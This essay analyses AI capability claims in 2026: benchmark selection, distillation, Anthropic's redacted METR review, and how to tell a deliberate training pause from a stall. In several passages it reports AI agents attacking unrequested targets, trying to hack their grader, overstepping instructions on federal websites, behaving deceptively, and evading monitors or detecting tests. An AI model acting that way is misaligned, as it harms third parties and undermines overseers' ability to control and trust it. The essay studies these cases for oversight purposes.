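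Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. But private tests may be biased in the other direction. To keep their questions secret, the people who run them often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, and some hosts may serve a degraded version.

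Prices for a fixed capability fall quickly. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance, for example, halved roughly every three months for about two years. At that rate, a capability would sell for about 40% of its launch price by the time open models matched it four months later. Prices for harder skills probably fall more slowly, since the GPT-3.5 estimate is based on an exam that small models soon mastered.

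In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think open models became a serious threat in the summer of 2026. They write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. If open models stay close at a fraction of the cost, they expect the leaders' profit margins to fall sharply. In September, OpenAI cut prices and Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5.5. Competition from open models could explain these lower prices, but so could falling costs.

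Prices per token overstate the saving from a cheaper model when it needs more tokens for the same work. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than US models. A model that costs a quarter as much per token but uses twice as many tokens saves 50%, rather than the 75% its price per token suggests.

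### The argument over copying

Closed developers attribute part of this catching up to distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes large covert campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. It accuses Zhipu of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading US models, and says distillation has helped overseas developers keep pace. Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut data harvesting by 90% to 99%.

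This explanation suits Anthropic, because if rivals depend on copying and Anthropic can stop them, its lead of a few months is safer than it looks. The explanation may well be true, but Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders can't check how much data the copiers took or how much it helped them.

scaling01 looked for indirect evidence and found that, since some time between August and October 2025, the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than US ones on Artificial Analysis's main index, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain that. So could the fact that following is easier than leading, or heavy training on the skills the index tests. The comparison also used the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, which exaggerates the pattern.

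How far Chinese models lag during 2027 will be a better test of whether copying mattered. If it mattered a great deal and Anthropic's defences work, the lag should grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and had a shorter lag than its predecessor, but Moonshot had probably finished most of the training before the announcement.

Companies that don't distil have their own reasons to criticise distillation. In June, Microsoft AI (2026) introduced MAI-Thinking-1, a model it built from scratch. It said capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", and argued that distilled intelligence is quicker to acquire but harder to steer. It also described the model as competitive with others "of similar size". That comparison is fair for a buyer with a fixed computing budget, but it doesn't include frontier models.

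### Choosing the tests

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents. Moonshot included no tests of long documents, cybersecurity, biology, advanced mathematics or how many tokens the model needed. K3 later scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, in Epoch AI's first results on the difficult FrontierMath benchmark.

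The choice of tests matters most when a result is close. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests. If the comparison had included four more tests that it lost, K3 would have won 19 of 39, which is less than half.

Independent indexes also depend on which tests their makers choose. On Artificial Analysis's main index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, scaling01 put K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind the US frontier. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Artificial Analysis index may be the better guide for a company buying a coding assistant, and ECI for someone asking how close Moonshot is to the frontier in general.

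US developers benefit from the same freedom. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI as a whole and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists Anthropic first on Artificial Analysis's index in October and Google first on Arena. So three companies could each truthfully claim to have the best model that autumn. The tests are also often weak. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

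### Settings, variants and dates

A developer can also change a score without changing the model. *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* left 23 of 500 coding problems out of its scores because their solutions did not run reliably on OpenAI's systems. If a model solved 75% of the other 477 and would have failed all 23, its score on the full set would be about 71.5%. That 3.5-point gap is larger than the 1.3 points separating the five best coding models in Amin's comparison. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly. The company disclosed both choices and reported that the prompt had not helped its older model o3.

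Software around the model can matter more. Benaich cites a controlled study in which changing the tools, context and feedback available to GLM-5.1 raised its success rate on 100 coding tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%. A developer that tests its own model with carefully tuned tools and a rival's with standard ones could report a wide lead even if the two models were equally capable.

In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants of Llama 4 to climb a leaderboard, and perhaps of training on test questions. Meta disputed this, according to Stanford HAI. Privately testing several variants can inflate a rating even if nobody cheats. If ten equally good variants each receive a rating with a typical random error of 5 points, the highest-rated one will appear about 8 points better than it is, which is as large as Anthropic's lead over xAI on Arena in March 2026.

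Old figures for a rival can have a similar effect. Cloutier and colleagues write that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service. But they published in late August and used an OpenAI figure from the end of March. If OpenAI's volume had doubled in those five months, the two companies would have been about level. The Fireworks figure also comes from the announcement of a funding round.

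A model that trails the frontier looks closest to it on launch day. Moonshot compared K3 with recent rivals, as GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old and Fable 5 just over five weeks old. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, less than seven weeks after K3's announcement. On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's count. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because 29 more days had passed. Anthropic had meanwhile raised the top score from Fable 5.1's level to Fable 5.2's.

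Comparing launch dates can also understate a leading developer's advantage. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Measuring a rival's lag behind the model from that date would add six weeks.

### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders have the most trouble assessing claims about work inside a company. METR's autumn assessment was meant to help, and it found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

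METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge how METR interpreted it, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity did not justify withholding a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning increased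 concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's request is a good test of the stated reason. Anthropic can reasonably fear that publication would help OpenAI or Moonshot. It has less obvious reason to fear this from a confidential copy for a parliamentary committee, unless it expects a leak.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly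 two" would have told readers more.

If anything, Anthropic understated the acceleration here, although a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate it. One possible reason is that a high figure raises questions about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may also have been cautious about an uncertain number.

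The February edition had similar weaknesses. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. Publishing a single internal figure doesn't help much either. Kwa showed that Anthropic's figure for code per engineer was compatible with very different speed-ups in coding, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

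Anthropic has also limited some outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. METR was already working with Anthropic's internal data at the time, so the company was accepting some scrutiny while choosing who carried it out.

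### What OpenAI gave away

In November, OpenAI instead published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pachocki wrote that the figures would help competitors judge where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this concern. Within two days, Cotra and Denain used the data to estimate how much OpenAI's pretraining had sped up, which nobody outside the company could have done before.

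The disclosure probably benefited OpenAI too, because the latest results showed rapid improvement and a stronger model in reserve when the company was struggling to raise as much money as it wanted. But the same chart showed nearly three years in which pretraining had hardly improved. That part of the chart is more believable because OpenAI could have left it out by starting the series in 2026.

One company's openness can put pressure on another. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic published its loss curve four days later. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in the same post, suspects that the unredacted METR report contains such figures, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic judged them too sensitive to publish in early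 November but safe to publish a month later, after OpenAI had published its own.

### Which claims deserve more weight

Statements against a developer's interest are usually the best evidence. In Moonshot's own table, K3 failed to beat Fable 5 on 23 of the 35 tests Moonshot had chosen. Those 23 results are stronger evidence of a gap than the 12 wins are of parity. But it isn't always obvious whether a statement is against a developer's interest. When Anthropic warns that AI is improving dangerously fast, it invites regulation, and it also tells investors that its products are improving fast.

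Claims that outsiders can test come next, which gives open-weight developers an advantage. Anyone can download K3 and test it, even if its developer dislikes the results, and independent scores appeared within about a day of its announcement. Outsiders can also test closed models once they are on sale, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. An assessment like METR's is much stronger evidence than a company's own claims about its internal models. METR controlled its own conclusions, but it depends on developers' goodwill for future access.

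A prospectus's statements about present facts, such as revenue or models already built, are more credible because false ones can bring legal liability. A launch-day benchmark table carries much less legal risk. Forecasts of what the next model will do are less credible because they usually favour the developer, nobody can test them yet, and the law is lenient towards forecasts made in good faith.

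## Telling a deliberate slowdown from a technical stall

When a developer's next model is late or disappointing, outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether the developer's methods have stopped working, whether it is holding back a better model, or whether a rule or safety check is in the way. The difference matters to investors because a stall gives rivals time to catch up and could last for years, whereas a finished model waiting for safeguards could go on sale within weeks.

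### The quiet weeks of August 2026

The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier in mid-August as "sort of paused". There was no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic had each held models back, Google seemed to have fallen behind again, and the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content to let others lead. White House vetting of frontier models before wide release was still only a plan, so it probably explains little of the pause.

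OpenAI gave reasons for its delay. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, and it paused some internal development. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) explains that a critical model can find and exploit severe unknown flaws in real software, or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets, without human help. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that day, also cites the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of the company's agents attacked outside targets nobody had asked them to attack.

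Outsiders could check the incident because Hugging Face published a technical timeline and METR investigated, but they had no comparable way to check that the training had stopped. They could not have detected the halt from capability scores either. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a two-week halt would leave scores about half a point lower than expected, and the margin of error for a single model is about six points. Progress across the whole frontier would have to stop for about five months before the shortfall exceeded that margin.

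The best evidence against a stall came afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, Astra was the first of the company's models to meet the critical threshold. GPT-6 Astra then set a new high on the ECI. OpenAI could not have released such a model if its methods had failed that summer.

### The September pause, GPT-6.1 Astra and restricted models

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that news of the halt came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, they found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident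 in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

The SEC confirmed that the agents had reached no non-public information. The evaluator Transluce alleged that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried to hack an Education Department website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. So outsiders could corroborate the reason for the pause, but they had to rely on OpenAI's word that the pause happened. The dates are also unclear. OpenAI later said the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, which would mean it began five days before the public heard of it. Condon places the summer's halt in July, although OpenAI announced its RL pause in August.

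GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge because no independent test results are public. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. If OpenAI had really shelved it because of weak capability, we might expect its successor to be weak or very late. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and clearly beat GPT-6 Astra on Kelly and colleagues' test of questions that people find easy. That makes a general stall at OpenAI unlikely, but it doesn't show how capable GPT-6.1 was.

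Even if OpenAI's explanation is entirely true, it describes a kind of technical failure, because the company had trained a model that it could not make behave well enough to sell. If that kept happening, customers would see slower progress while the models' underlying capability continued to rise.

If a developer offered its best model only to approved users, with no public version, public rankings could show a plateau that did not exist. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. This arrangement hides little about general progress, because outsiders can test Fable on mathematics, coding or office work. They learn less about its cybersecurity and biology skills, since Fable might fail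 a hacking test because of its safeguards.

### Proposals to slow the whole frontier

OpenAI's pauses were decisions by one company, but on the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

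Amodei does not want training to stop. The plan is for companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and for outsiders to confirm that they have. It has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
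- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adding required risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* the same month that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. That vagueness makes a slowdown harder to verify, because a company that has never stated a limit can't break one and could describe any disappointing year as pacing.

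Under Pachocki's more concrete proposal, developers would agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The example milestone quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects existing audits to become less reliable as models improve, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

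Kaplan shares the aim but would not rely on loss. oaoage reports that Anthropic intends to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. These are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, since a model could get better at evading its monitors without any change in its pretraining loss. They are also harder to measure. METR spent more than two months inside Anthropic and could still give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up.

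### How a limit on loss could fail

A limit on loss that applies to several developers has to use a unit that is comparable across their models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic appear closer to the limit than it was.

A developer could also exploit this. Suppose a model has reached a limit of 0.70, and its developer retrains it with a tokenizer that cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens. If the model predicts the text equally well, its loss per token rises to about 0.737. At the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February, that would allow nearly three months of further progress before the model reached the limit again. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared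 test set.

Other tricks would be harder to catch, such as adding training data that worsens the measured loss in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to reveal abilities its developer had hidden. They note that Pachocki doesn't specify who would judge compliance.

A developer that obeyed the limit honestly would still have good reason to move its money and researchers into RL. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than continued pretraining. RL rewards results, so a model may learn to get the reward by cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system grading them. Progress would also continue, as Ivanov's data suggest that a cap on loss would at most halve the pace. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already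 good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about an "overhang", meaning progress that developers have made but are not yet using. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. If the limit halved the pace for a year, the frontier would gain about 7 ECI points instead of 14, and a developer that then broke the agreement might quickly recover most of the other 7. Thieves could also take the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They still support the simple version of the proposal, because even a temporary delay provides extra time and developers could improve the standard later.

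A limit would also make loss less useful for detecting a stall. If every developer stopped just short of the agreed limit, flat loss curves would be normal, including for a developer that couldn't have exceeded the limit anyway. That developer could sign the agreement without giving anything up and take credit for restraint.

### Suspicions about motive

In the earlier profit example, a leader that stopped while its rivals continued lost more than three-quarters of its profit. A long pause by one company would therefore be strong evidence that it meant what it said. An 11-day pause costs much less, so it is weaker evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check what it would otherwise have earned.

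Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei was proposing rules for a race that Anthropic was winning, while preparing to sell shares. Amodei does say that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether pacing would protect the leader depends on the type of limit. Suppose a rival is four months behind. If everyone's pace halves, the rival needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. If everyone must stop at the same fixed level, the rival reaches it four months after the leader does. Pachocki's limits are of this fixed kind, so the leader would lose its lead under them.

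Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which they would have had less reason to do if it mainly locked in Anthropic's lead. Musk's support is weaker evidence because SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic. Support from any developer was also weaker evidence that month, because President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes", so calling for a general slowdown was unlikely to bring one about.

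A shortage of chips may have made September's pause convenient for OpenAI, because chips that aren't training models can serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff at about the time OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. But the August pause came before Astra's release, so Astra's popularity can't explain it, and a shortage caused by demand for a new model is little evidence that progress has stalled.

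Siegler also mentions the suspicion that companies pause to save money before a share sale. This doesn't fit OpenAI well, since Altman ruled out a 2026 offering in the same month as the second pause. Short pauses also save little when a company has to pay for its data centres whether or not it uses them.

A company that says it is slowing down deliberately may be covering for weak results, since it would rather tell investors that its next model is too dangerous to release than that it is mediocre. OpenAI had a motive to do this in the autumn, when it was struggling to raise as much money as it wanted. But Astra's scores, the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss and the stronger internal model in OpenAI's published data all count against this explanation. The suspicion is hardest to dismiss for GPT-6.1, where the evidence comes from inside the company.

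### Observations that separate the cases

A developer that is deliberately holding back should have something in reserve that a stalled developer would not, such as a better unreleased model, training methods it isn't using, or chips it has moved to safety work.

| Observation | Methods have stopped working | Developer is holding back | Rules or safety checks delay release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | Little better than the public one | Clearly better, unless training has stopped too | Clearly better |
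| Loss for the compute used | Higher than the scaling law predicts | As predicted | As predicted |
| Compute spent on improving capability | Steady or rising | Falls, or moves to safety work | Steady |
| Small experimental models | Stop improving at a given compute | Keep improving | Keep improving |
| Rivals | Slow down if they depend on the same methods | Continue, unless they agreed to slow down | Slow down where the same rules apply |
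| When the restriction ends | No jump | A jump in capability | A strong release soon afterwards |

Internal loss curves are most useful when a developer keeps training but delays its releases. If it has stopped large training runs, its curve will be flat, as it would be in a stall. Small experiments could then help, because developers use them to predict how larger models will perform. They are not conclusive, since some methods that fail in small models work in large ones, and vice versa.

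A jump after a pause can also be mistaken for evidence of a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026 after nearly three flat years, but gw attributes the drop to the company fixing its own problems. A jump is better evidence of restraint if it follows the end of a limit that the developer announced beforehand.

Outside evaluators could better tell a deliberate slowdown from a stall by running their own tests on unreleased models than by studying any published curve. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic fell short of that standard, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic also did not let METR assess how much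 computing power went to improving capability and how much to safety, or publish the company's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Those figures would show whether a company was moving resources away from capability and whether its research was still producing better methods.

A developer could make a future pause much easier to verify by first giving evaluators a forecast that states the loss and test scores it expects from its next large training run and how much compute the run would use. If it later resumed training and matched the forecast with the same compute, few people could reasonably say that the pause had hidden a stall. A large shortfall would suggest that its methods had been failing, even if the company had said it paused for safety.
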